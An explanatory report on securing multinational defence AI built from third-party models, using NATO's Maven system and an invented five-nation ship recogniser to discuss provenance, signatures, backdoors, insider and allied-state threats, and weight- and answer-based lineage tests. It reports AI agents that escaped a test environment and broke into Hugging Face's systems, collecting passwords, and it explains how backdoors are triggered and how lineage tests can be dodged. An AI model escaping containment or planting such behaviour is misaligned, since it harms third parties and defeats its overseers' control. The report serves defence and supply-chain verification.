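# Security of multinational defence AI built from third-party model components

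## What a multinational defence AI system is made of

A multinational defence AI system is a military computer system that several countries use together and that relies on machine-learning models for tasks such as finding ships in satellite images or summarising intelligence reports. Its parts rarely come from a single source. One company may supply the software and another the model, while one member state provides the servers and other members provide the data. A component is any model, data, software, hardware or outside service that the system depends on. A fault or deliberate change in any component can make the system's results wrong for every country using it, and the officers who act on those results have often had no contact with the people who made the component.

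### NATO's Maven Smart System

One such system now in use is NATO's Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors into a single picture of the battlefield. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, an American data-integration company, has been the main industrial partner since then, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. NATO's IT agency, the NCIA, completed the purchase of a NATO version on 25 March 2025. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) reports that the process took only six months from stated requirement to purchase. The system is used by Allied Command Operations, the half of NATO's command structure that plans and runs operations.

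Most of the public detail on how Maven works concerns the American version. According to CSIS, that version uses image-recognition models to mark possible targets in satellite or drone footage with a yellow box, and human analysts check the labels. Language models let staff query the data in ordinary English. The platform also takes in results from other companies' AI. In one example that Palantir published in March 2026, Maven received objects detected by an outside system and passed them to language-model assistants for analysis. If the outside detector is wrong, or if someone has tampered with it, the error looks like any other detection in Maven.

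Palantir built and delivered the Maven software, though the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), a NATO training command in Norway, says engineers from two NATO bodies also helped develop it. Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs NATO's Maven task force, says that NATO owns the data, keeps it on its own servers and controls every software update. A Palantir employee says the same in *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, an article from the military-communications association AFCEA. The article puts the number of users above 10,000. In October 2026, after restrictions on Ukraine's use of a SpaceX satellite service had alarmed European governments, a Palantir executive went further and told Reuters that neither the company nor the US government could switch Maven off. The Reuters report, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO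 AI system* (Gray, 2026), also notes that Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their own forces. The head of Germany's cyber command had called it "inconceivable" for a private company's employees to have access to the national military database.

These assurances come from the seller and the buyer, and they concern who can update the system or turn it off. They do not cover what is inside the models. If a model has a hidden flaw, the flaw remains when NATO copies the model onto its own server.

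The models come from several makers. SHAPE's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), an announcement from the headquarters of Allied Command Operations, describes a platform that supports any AI model, including those from France's Mistral AI and America's Meta, with more to follow. Both companies have published open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does. The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. NATO's Security Accreditation Board separately granted it full security accreditation, a formal decision that it may operate on the alliance's classified network.

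The platform kept growing before and after the accreditation board approved it in June, so a list of its parts made at that time would soon be out of date. In a Brussels speech shortly before the approval, David said his team had connected 15 systems in under a year and had brought in companies from France, Germany, Finland and Britain (AFCEA, *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, 2026). Military users also write their own applications inside Maven, and David counted more than 50 of them (Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, 2026). In July, the alliance's start-up accelerator, NATO DIANA (2026), announced ten further companies for a programme that builds on Maven.

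### Federated systems

NATO cannot order its members to hand over their models and data for inspection, and it has no central intelligence agency. *Fusion on paper or in practice* (Zuber and Herr, 2026), an Atlantic Council brief on military cloud computing, describes 32 separate national intelligence cycles, with each state deciding what to share, when and with whom. France, Germany and the United States also each use a different national scheme to certify cloud providers.

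Nations usually build a joint defence system by connecting their own systems in a federation. NATO defines a federation as an association whose members each keep control of their own capabilities and affairs but accept requirements they have negotiated in advance, and adds that it "is not hierarchical". The definition comes from Federated Mission Networking, NATO's programme for linking national command networks, which grew out of the network that allied forces shared in Afghanistan. A governing level under NATO's Military Committee sets the procedures, policies and standards, according to Allied Command Transformation, NATO's command for modernisation.

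Maven fits this only in part. NATO owns the platform centrally, but the nations keep some control over what they put into it. For example, the task force's head of AI told AFCEA that if an image's owner marks it "not for targeting", a tag in the file can stop it from appearing in the targeting tools.

Federated learning is a way of training one shared model in which each party keeps its own data and exchanges model updates with the others. A federated system may or may not use federated learning, and the example that follows does not.

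### An invented example: five nations and one ship-recognition model

The five nations in this example are invented, as are all their figures. Nations A, B, C, D and E share a system that recognises ships in satellite images. They start from a model that a company publishes. Nation A trains it further, a contractor in nation B compresses it, each nation adds a small piece of its own, and nation C hosts the result on its servers.

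Products close to this arrangement are already on sale. In September 2026, *SATIM autorise les services à entraîner son IA d'imagerie satellitaire SAR* (Intelligence Online, 2026) reported that SATIM, a Polish company, was about to present a product that lets intelligence services retrain its models on their own radar images without exposing those images. Two months later, SATIM had a contract to supply Poland's military with software that analyses satellite imagery automatically (Adamowski, 2026, *Germany, Poland tap SATIM to analyze military satellite imagery*).

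The invented model starts as a file of 300 million weights. To process a picture, the computer turns the pixels into a list of numbers *x* and multiplies it by a table of weights *W*. It puts the result through a simple function and repeats these steps with the next table, until the last one gives a score for each type of ship. The information used to recognise a frigate is spread across the weights, so nobody can read the file and find where "frigate" is stored. This makes inspecting a model very different from inspecting a program. A model like this one, used as the starting point for others, is called a base model.

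Nation A then fine-tunes the base model, which means training it further for a particular task. A's engineers feed in labelled satellite pictures, and after each batch the training software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. By the end, most of the 300 million weights have changed a little. The pictures are secret, so A passes on the new weights but not the pictures.

At 32 bits per weight the file takes up 1.2 gigabytes, too much for some of the small computers that the five navies carry. The contractor in nation B therefore applies quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision. It picks a step size *s* and replaces each weight *w* with the whole number *k* nearest to *w/s*, so that *w* ≈ *s* × *k*. With a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 12, which the computer reads back as 0.12. Whole numbers from −127 to 127 fit into 8 bits, so the file shrinks to about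 300 megabytes. (Real tools choose a separate step for each block of weights, which adds a little to the size.) Together, the 300 million tiny rounding errors may change how the model classes a ship that the 32-bit version only just classed as a tanker, so test results for A's version do not automatically hold for B's.

The next component is the adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour. In a common design, the large table *W* stays fixed and training produces two thin tables, *P* and *Q*, so that the model works with *W* + *PQ*. If *W* has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it holds 1,048,576 weights. If *P* is 1,024 by 8 and *Q* is 8 by 1,024, the adapter holds 16,384, one sixty-fourth as many. Nation D can therefore teach the shared model to recognise the fishing boats of its own coast and send its ships a small file instead of a new model. But D trained its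 adapter against one particular set of weights, so on next year's compressed model the same adapter may do something D has never tested.

Nation C loads the compressed model and the five adapters onto its servers, where all five nations can send images for analysis. Nation D also puts a copy on a field computer aboard a patrol vessel, for use when the satellite link is down. To save computing time, D's technicians merge the adapter into the main weights, producing a single file in which the two can't be told apart. The officer on the bridge depends on work by the publisher, nation A, the contractor in B and D's own technicians, and also on nation C when the link is up.

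### Records, fingerprints and hidden behaviour

A component's provenance is its documented history, including who made it, what it was made from, and who changed it. Lineage is the part of provenance that covers which earlier models a model's weights derive from. The lineage of the copy on the patrol vessel runs from the company's base model through A's fine-tuned model and the contractor's compressed model, with D's adapter added along the way. Its full provenance would also include the training images, the software, the dates and the people responsible. An AI bill of materials is a structured list of such components and their dependencies on each other. The G7 calls it an SBOM for AI, after the "software bill of materials" that programmers already use.

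Engineers identify the exact file a record refers to by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 64-character hash from a file of any size. If nation D computes the same hash as the contractor did, the two hold identical files. A hash cannot show whether one file was made from another. Quantisation rewrites practically the whole file, so the compressed model's hash is as unrelated to the original's as a forgery's would be.

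A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a certain key approved a file and that the file has not changed since. The contractor signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if somebody alters the file on its way to nation D, but it does not detect changes made before the contractor signed or a signature made by a thief with the contractor's stolen key.

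This gap is serious because a model can contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Suppose someone has trained the ship model to label any vessel with a certain pattern painted on its deck as a fishing boat. The model still scores as well as ever on ordinary test images, which lack the pattern. The publisher, a member of A's training team or an employee of the contractor could have planted the behaviour. If they did so before the model was signed, every hash and signature further down the chain will still be valid.

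"Attestation" has two meanings in this field, and documents often don't specify which one applies. A build attestation is a signed statement of how a component was produced. The contractor's might list the hashes of the model it received and the model it delivered, along with the quantisation tool and settings it used. A remote attestation is a signed report from a computer's hardware of what software and model the computer has loaded. Nation C's server could send one to nation D as evidence that only the agreed model is handling D's images. An accurate build attestation doesn't show that C has loaded the model it describes, and an accurate remote attestation doesn't show that the loaded model is free of backdoors.

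### Three questions no nation can answer alone

A navy that relies on the shared model needs to know where the model came from, whether it has been altered, and which version is running. In the invented example, the evidence is spread among the parties.

| Party | What it can see for itself | What it must learn from others |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher | How it trained the base model | What anyone did with the model afterwards |
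| Nation A | Its training images and the fine-tuned weights | What went into the base model |
| The contractor in nation B | The file it received, its tools and settings, the file it delivered | How A trained the model, and on which images |
| Nation C | What its own servers have loaded | How the model and the other nations' adapters came about |
| Nations D and E | Their own adapters and field computers | Everything before delivery, and what C's servers are running |

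Nation D holds a compressed file and a label with a name on it. To trace the file's origin, D needs the contractor's records and then A's, and A will not release its images. To check for alteration, D can compare hashes only if the contractor supplies a reference value that D has reason to trust, and a match does not rule out changes made before that value was computed. Which version is running is harder to establish than origin or alteration. With two compressed models in circulation and two releases of each nation's adapter, there are twenty possible pairings, of which the nations may have tested five. D can check the computers on its own ships, but it has to take C's word for what runs on C's servers unless their hardware supports remote attestation.

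Real allies face the same problem. *NATO's digital arsenal*, a commentary from the European think tank ECFR, describes American software for operating drones that its makers present as open source. Developers at two European drone manufacturers said that the source code for substantial parts is withheld from them, so a government that adopted the software as delivered could not verify what it does on its own aircraft. This evidence is limited, because it comes from only two manufacturers and the commentary argues for a European alternative. Model weights pose a harder problem than withheld source code, because engineers could read the code if its owner released it, but could not read the weights even if they were released.

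At their 2026 summit in Ankara, the allies pledged to make their new AI models interoperable, according to ECFR. A general quoted in Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) imagined a commander receiving contradictory reports from two nations' models, and said that "no single nation is able to solve that alone". He asked for agreed standards on how nations train and document their models.

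## Listing the components and the ways each could be attacked

Before the allies can agree on how to document their models, each needs a list of what the shared system depends on. Engineers usually draw this list as a dependency graph, in which each point is a component and an arrow from one component to another means that the first uses the second. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, distinguish this from a lineage graph, in which the points are files, such as datasets and models, and the arrows are the steps that turn one file into the next. The five nations need both. Nation C never loads the publisher's base model, so an inventory of C's servers would omit it, even though every label those servers produce depends on it.

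A good place to start drawing is a result, such as the word "tanker" on a screen in nation D. The analyst asks which component produced the label, what went into making that component, and what it needs to run. The analyst then asks the same questions about each answer until a supplier declines to respond. In the table below, which covers the invented five-nation system, a dagger marks every input that another nation or company controls.

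| Component | Who controls it | What went into it | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The publisher | Images from the web† | Training software†, chips† |
| Fine-tuned model | Nation A | Base model†, A's secret images | Training software†, chips† |
| Compressed model | Contractor in nation B | Fine-tuned model† | Quantisation tool† |
| D's adapter (the other four are alike) | Nation D | Compressed model†, D's coastal images | Training software† |
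| Shared service | Nation C | Compressed model†, C's adapter, four other adapters† | Serving software†, servers† |
| Merged model on the patrol vessel | Nation D | Compressed model†, D's adapter | Field computer† |

The weights change hands eleven times. The publisher passes them to A, which passes them to the contractor. The contractor sends the compressed model to all five nations, because each needs a copy to train its adapter on, and then A, B, D and E send their adapters to C. At each handover, the recipient has to decide what to check. Once the system is running, images also flow into C and labels flow out all day, across the same borders.

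Each piece of software marked with a dagger has its own graph of dependencies. Cesarano and Monperrus put together a typical AI system from 48 open-source projects and counted their dependencies. The projects list 4,664 packages (ready-made pieces of code) as direct dependencies. Those packages pull in others, for a total of 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. The packages add nearly four lines for every line in the 48 projects. A ship recogniser would need fewer parts, since the 48 projects include software for jobs like searching document collections. But the count also leaves out graphics-chip drivers and the further dependencies of components written in C and C++. Nobody will check all of this code by hand, so a navy has to decide how far down the dependency graph to check.

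### Five classes of component

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) sorts components into five classes in guidance that it updated in March 2026. It published the guidance with seven cyber or intelligence agencies, from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

| Class | Main threat | How it could happen in the invented system |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Somebody alters the training data so that the model learns something false | A labeller in nation A marks one navy's supply ships as tankers |
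| Models | Somebody alters the weights or hides a malicious program in the model file | The contractor returns a model with a backdoor |
| Software | One of the many libraries has a flaw or contains planted code | A's training software installs a malicious update |
| Infrastructure and hardware | An attacker gets in through the drivers or firmware of AI chips | C's servers run altered firmware |
| Third-party services | A supplier's poor security exposes its customers | An intruder reaches C's servers through the company that maintains them |

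The agencies also list the risk that people who hold a model can sometimes work out what was in its training data, or at least whether a particular example was. This matters a good deal to nation A, which gives its model's weights to a foreign contractor and four other governments and may therefore be giving away some information about its secret images.

Much of the advice is written for organisations that buy from vendors. For example, the agencies recommend requiring a bill of materials and writing audit rights and limits on data use into contracts, but Nation D has no contract with A's training team. The agencies also advise taking models from "trusted and reputable providers". This is sensible advice for choosing between companies, but it is of little use to D, whose government has already decided to trust A. The guidance is most useful to the five nations as a checklist for finding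 entries missing from the graph.

### Who could attack, and what they would gain

An attack at the publisher could reach the most systems, although the publisher has the least control over where its model is used. Someone at the publisher who plants a backdoor in the base model could affect all five navies and every other user, provided the backdoor survives A's fine-tuning and the contractor's rounding. The attacker would gain a hidden weakness in many systems at once and could exploit it in any that later proved important. An outsider who breaks into the publisher's training computers could do the same.

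A repository intruder breaks into the website from which nation A downloads the base model and can replace the file. This harms only those who download it afterwards. A would notice the swap if it checked the file against a hash obtained from the publisher by another route. If A does not notice, a malicious file could run code on the computers where A keeps its secret images. Attackers can also upload malicious models without breaking in, because anyone can upload a model. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, researchers reported in February 2024 that about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them.

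The contractor in nation B is better placed to mount an attack than either of them. It rewrites the file after A has finished testing, and any other change would be hard to notice among the expected ones. A dishonest employee could add a backdoor for one type of ship, or keep a copy of A's model to sell. Somebody who broke into the contractor's systems could do the same in its name. In early 2026, attackers got into the automated release process of LiteLLM, a widely used AI software package, and published a version that stole users' cloud credentials and access keys. Cesarano and Monperrus cite this as a case where signatures don't help, because the genuine release system produced the malicious version.

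As host, nation C sees every image its partners send and every label that goes back, so it could learn which ports nation E is watching and how well E's adapter works. C can also turn the service off, and it could give one partner worse results than the others without changing a model file. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how a server's settings can direct some requests to a different model while the approved one stays in place, unchanged.

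An insider in a partner nation has authorised access to that nation's part of the system, and the possible damage depends on the part. Someone who trains E's adapter can spoil E's results, while someone who labels images for A can affect all five nations and might not need to change many labels. Cesarano and Monperrus cite work by Carlini and Terzis, who planted a backdoor in one kind of image model by contaminating 0.01% of its training data. If nation A fine-tuned on 100,000 images, that share would be ten images, though the figure may not carry over to a ship recogniser. A loyal insider could also cause this damage if deceived. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study made with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, concludes that people are more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power, partly because attackers can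 trick them.

The eight agencies discuss vendors and malicious actors in general, but not allied governments. A partner state can use whatever its own insiders can reach, and may also be able to compel companies on its territory. Government B, for example, might order the contractor to hand over A's weights or change them. Disputes between allies could provide a motive. In a dispute with D over fishing grounds, B would benefit if D's patrol vessels overlooked B's trawlers. B might also want to know which coasts its partners are watching. The main argument against this concern is that the other four would probably stop sharing with B if they found out. But they might not find out, since the Atlantic Council's researchers warn that interference with a complex AI system is hard to tell from an ordinary failure. The case for listing a partner state rests on its access and possible motives, not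 on a known incident.

### How far flawed models spread

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, measured how widely people use models with known security flaws. They started from 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security company's scanner had flagged by January 2026. The scanner looks for files that can run code when loaded, unsafe operations that occur while a model is running, and backdoors built into a model's structure. The researchers searched GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, for the exact name of each flagged model, and used model descriptions on Hugging Face to find out which flagged models had served as a base for others.

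Of the flagged models, 3,757 (22%) appeared in the code of at least one project, with 21,313 mentions across 5,040 projects. Some of those projects published a total of 185 software packages, mostly ready-to-run bundles. Only 136 flagged models had served as a base for further training, but these had 419 derivatives in total. In another count, 1,239 web applications on Hugging Face used a flagged model.

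One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads. Other developers had fine-tuned it into 24 models, only four of which had moved to a safer file format. The scanner had not checked most of the 24, so someone who downloaded one would probably see no warning. The flagged model with the most derivatives had 100. It was a version of YOLO, a family of object-recognition models that a ship-recognition project might start from.

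The researchers then examined how developers load these models, using 1,156 program files from 817 projects. They found no check on the model's hash or origin in any of the recurring patterns. They identified 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that was relevant to its flaw, and the conditions for the flaw were present in 553 of them. In 261 cases, the developer had left out or switched off a safeguard that the loading function offered. In some other cases, the function had no safeguard.

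These counts measure exposure and do not show that anyone exploited the flaws. A flag from an automatic scanner does not prove malice either, and the most-mentioned model was one that Hugging Face itself uses for testing. However, a search for exact names misses any program that assembles the name as it runs, so the true number of uses is probably higher.

Of the flagged models, 3,765 had a named parent, and the scanner had flagged that parent in only 57 cases. Unless the scanner missed many parents, most of the flaws came in when somebody made or saved the new version. Finding that a base model is clean would therefore give nation D little information about the file that the contractor delivers.

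### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

In March 2026 Britain ordered 20 uncrewed K3 Scout boats from Kraken, a British company. According to the Royal Navy's *Navy to buy 20 uncrewed boats as testbeds for future operations* (2026), the contract was worth £12.3 million and the boats were for the Coastal Forces Squadron and 47 Commando Royal Marines. In August the *Telegraph* reported that cameras on the boats had been contacting an internet address in China. The signals were "heartbeats", short messages a device sends to show that it is switched on and working.

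The Ministry of Defence confirmed part of this. In a statement carried by the Hindustan Times' *China-linked cameras found in UK Navy drones, spark security alarm*, it said that a routine cyber assessment had found an issue in one of the boat's sub-systems, but that an investigation had found "no evidence of MoD data or systems being accessed, compromised or transmitted externally". Even if that is true, a leak is still possible. A heartbeat can also carry a device's location, according to Business Standard's *UK Navy finds Chinese parts in unmanned vessels, officials deny data breach*, and TWZ, a defence news site, raised the possibility that the ministry does not count such signals as its data. Singsit (2026), in *UK MoD plays down leak fears over China-linked K3 USV cameras*, reported that the ministry would neither confirm nor deny that it had cut the cameras off from the internet.

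Kraken had bought the cameras from another company, which had given assurances about their security, but those cameras contained parts from yet another source. Kraken described them as compliant with the NDAA, a US defence law that restricts equipment from certain manufacturers, many of them Chinese. A list of direct suppliers would have shown only a British boatbuilder and raised no concern. The problem extends beyond Britain, because US Special Operations Command has bought the same type of boat, which has also taken part in NATO trials in the Baltic. Eight months earlier, *China* (Pollard, 2025), a British defence minister's written answer to Parliament, had acknowledged a risk from Chinese components "across our alliances". ThePrint's *UK steps up scrutiny of defense supply chain after China scare* reports that after the discovery, officials began checking whether other defence contractors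 used cameras from the same supplier. They could have looked this up if they had had a dependency graph for each system.

The other incident was at Hugging Face, which detected intruders in its internal systems in mid-July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran code on a computer that processes uploads. The intruders then collected passwords and moved to other machines. They were AI agents, and they carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later identified its own models, including an unreleased prototype, as the source. The agents had escaped from a closed test environment. According to the programmer Willison (2026), they had also found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a product companies use to bring in third-party software packages.

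Anyone who had downloaded a model from the site needed to know whether the agents had changed any files. Hugging Face wrote that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models and had verified that its own software packages were clean. The statement about models is weaker, because it means only that investigators had found nothing so far. Later findings supported it. Schneier (2026) noted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with cybersecurity tests. But such findings have limits. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents gained permission to change some of the company's source code, although investigators found no unauthorised change that reached users.

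If nation A had recorded the hash of its base model in June, it could have downloaded the file again in August and compared hashes to check within a few minutes whether the file had changed. If it had first downloaded the model in August, it would have needed a hash from the publisher or would have had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. A NATO member might not have that model on its approved list, so it would be wise to choose and vet in advance a model it can run itself.

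### Whether the risks are new

The Atlantic Council's researchers argue that the vulnerabilities AI brings into military systems are not "fundamentally new in kind" compared with existing cyber risks. They think the consequences are different, because commanders may come to depend on AI to see and decide under pressure. They base this on expert interviews, a closed workshop and scenario exercises. But Cesarano and Monperrus argue that the software industry's usual defences do not transfer to trained models.

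Their first reason is that training is not repeatable. A customer who suspects tampering with an ordinary program can rebuild it from the source code and compare hashes. This fails with a model because computers round their sums, and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1.00 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.01. Graphics chips split up large sums and don't always add the parts in the same order, and the differences grow over millions of training steps. Two training runs on the same data therefore give different weights even when nobody has tampered with either, so a hash mismatch can't show whether tampering occurred.

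The second reason is that a model can have several parents. A developer can average the weights of two models, or train a small model to imitate a large one. Ordinary programs also combine code from many sources, as Cesarano and Monperrus's own count of 11,508 packages illustrates, so this is less novel than they suggest. But a program's libraries usually remain identifiable as separate pieces of code, whereas merging models produces a single set of numbers in which the parents are no longer distinct.

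The third is coupled behaviour, where components depend on each other in ways that no software enforces. A program stops with an error message if it calls a function that its library no longer has, but loading an adapter onto the wrong version of a model produces no such error. Programmers already use "lockfiles" to fix the exact version of every package, and Cesarano and Monperrus propose a similar remedy for whole AI systems.

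Both incidents of 2026 fit the Atlantic Council's view. A camera that contacts an unexpected address and a dataset that runs code are familiar security problems, and good network monitoring helps against both. The study by Nguyen and colleagues also seems to support this view. They closely examined 289 of the flagged models and found 237 flaws in how files load, 59 in how models run, and no backdoors. But their scanner cannot detect a model corrupted through its training data, so finding no backdoors is weak evidence that they are rare.

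The evidence so far supports the Atlantic Council's account of how attackers get in, and a nation that neglects passwords and updates will gain little from studying backdoors. Cesarano and Monperrus are right about what happens afterwards, when the owner of a trained model wants to know whether somebody has altered it, but that problem is smaller than it first appears because some steps in the chain are repeatable. For example, if the contractor declares the tool and settings it used for simple quantisation, nation A can round its own copy of the weights in the same way and compare the hashes, which would expose any other change the contractor had made. The other four nations cannot check nation A's training run this way, because they do not have the images and would end up with different weights even if they did.

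## Finding out which earlier models a model derives from

Nation A can check the contractor's rounding only because it knows which file the contractor started from. For most published models, nobody outside the developer knows this. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for tracing models, reports that Hugging Face hosts 2.9 million model repositories. The site lets developers name a parent model but does not require them to or verify what they write, and more than 60% of its models have no parent listed. A navy that wants to know where such a model came from has to look for evidence in the model itself.

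### Publisher, lineage and operational control

In January 2026 South Korea's science ministry disqualified Naver Cloud, a Korean company, from a competition to build a national AI model. Naver had published its model under its own name, but the model's vision encoder, which turns images into numbers for the rest of the model, came from Qwen, a model family made by China's Alibaba. Naver acknowledged this, according to Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project*. The ministry allowed teams to use open-source tools but required them to train from newly initialised weights, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Using the encoder did not give Alibaba any control over Naver's model, because open weights run on the user's own computers.

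A single country label runs together three facts that this case keeps apart.

| Fact | What it tells a navy | In the invented five-nation system |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Who released the file, and which country's law applies to them | A company released the base model, and the contractor in nation B delivered the compressed one |
| Lineage | Which earlier models the weights derive from, and so where flaws may have come from | Base model, then A's fine-tuned model, then the compressed model |
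| Operational control | Who hosts the model, sees its inputs, and can update it or switch it off | Nation C for the shared service, nation D for the patrol vessel |

*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists three more: the origin of the training data, the influence of other models that generated or graded it, and the model's observed behaviour.

Which of these matters depends on what a navy is worried about. If nation D thinks a foreign company might read its images or cut off the service, it should find out who hosts and updates the model. If D is worried about an inherited flaw, it needs to know the model's lineage, since experiments have shown that some planted backdoors survive fine-tuning. A legal ban on models from a named country could refer to any of the three facts in the table, so D has to settle what the ban means before it can decide what to test.

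### Comparing the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents statistical tests of whether two models share a lineage. Training normally starts from random weights, while fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights. The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the two models started from separate sets of random numbers. In symbols, this is H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' weights and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

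To test whether one model derives from another, testers need to know how similar two unrelated models would look. Training hundreds of new models to find out would be very expensive, so they use a property of neural networks instead. Each layer contains hidden units, which combine the incoming numbers using their own weights and pass on a result. If an engineer swaps units 1 and 2 and moves all their connections with them, the model gives exactly the same answers, and only the order of the numbers in the file changes. The random starting weights have no preferred order, and the usual training methods treat every unit alike, so training could just as easily have produced the swapped version. Statisticians call such versions exchangeable. A tester can make thousands of them by shuffling the hidden units, without training anything.

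The tester then measures how close the first model's weights are to the second's, and does the same for *T* shuffled copies of the first. If the models are independent, the original order has no special connection to the second model, so the original is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking. If *r* of the copies come at least as close as the original does, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + *r*) / (*T* + 1).

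If none of 99 shuffled copies is as close as the original, *p* is 0.01, so independent models would give such a result only once in a hundred tries. A fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order of units, so the original is much closer to it than any shuffled copy.

With 99 copies, *p* cannot fall below 0.01. To get stronger evidence, Zhu and colleagues pair each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. In related models, most units pair with the unit in the same position, while in independent models the pairing is random. They measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, convert the result into a p-value with a standard formula, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

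They tried this on 21 public models that share the design of Meta's Llama, which gives 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models was Llemma, a mathematics model trained on 750 billion further tokens (words or parts of words), equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. The p-value for Llemma and Llama 2 was still below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent. The researchers also tested Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, and confirmed that it derives from Llama 2 70B. Llama 3.1 70B, a later Meta model that shares the Llama name, gave a p-value of 0.571 when tested against Llama 2 70B in the same way, which is no evidence of shared weights.

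Someone who wants to hide a model's parent can defeat the basic test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that uses two tables of weights within the same layer. The model stops working unless both tables are shuffled in the same way, so the test checks whether both tables pair the hidden units with those of the other model in the same way. It still detected the relationship after the researchers replaced a layer and retrained it from scratch. It also showed which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta kept when it cut the model down to make Llama 3.2 3B. On 141 independent pairs the results behaved like p-values, but there is no mathematical proof that they always will. Neither version can distinguish a parent and its child from two models with a common ancestor.

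A similarity score without such a comparison can mislead. On 1 January 2026 the head of a Korean AI company accused a rival, Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model, citing a 96.8% similarity between certain weights. Upstage presented its full training records the next day in a live YouTube stream, and the accuser apologised the day after, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Those weights rescale numbers inside the model, and Upstage's chief executive said they look alike in any language model.

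Unrelated models can score high on cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction and has a maximum of 1. The lists (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) rise and fall in different places, but their cosine similarity is 2.99/3.02, or 0.99, because all the values are close to 1. Any reordering of the first list scores at least 0.98 against the original, so a comparison with shuffled copies would show that 0.99 is not unusual. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reported that Naver's vision encoder had scored 99.51% against Qwen's. The suspicion was correct in that case, but the score was less than three percentage points away from the one in the false case.

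Weight comparisons can also link files whose hashes differ. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a Mistral model with a copy compressed to about 4 bits per weight. The similarity was 0.998, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape, and their tool read only 149 megabytes of the 4.4-gigabyte file. In another test, the tool identified the correct parent for all 13 models whose parent was among its eight candidates. Nation D could use such a comparison to confirm that the contractor's compressed file derives from the public base model, but not to rule out other changes by the contractor.

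Most of this evidence comes from language models. The argument about shuffling also applies to a ship recogniser, because its hidden units can be reordered too, but the error rates may differ. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) reports a different test that worked about as well on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, as on Llama 3. The scores were 0.990 and 0.977, where 1 means that every true pair ranks above every false one. This is encouraging, although generating images is a different task from recognising ships.

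### Comparing the answers

A navy can often use a model but cannot obtain its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this case. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, a candidate parent and several control models, which do similar work but are not ancestors of the suspect. The tester records only the first token of each answer and avoids prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to". The tester counts how often the suspect agrees with the candidate and with each control. The test identifies the candidate as the parent only if the suspect agrees with it more often than with any control, by a margin too large to be explained by chance.

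Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 560. If the true rates were equal, chance would typically produce a gap of about 22 prompts. The gap here is 60, which is 2.7 times as large, and chance would produce a gap of 60 or more about three times in a thousand.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents that the test named were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true relationships. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports better results from a rerun on 176 models, with one false alarm in 2,400 unrelated pairs and 146 of 160 true relationships found. Using more prompts does not always help, because the test also picks up weaker similarities, some of which come from similar training data instead of a shared parent.

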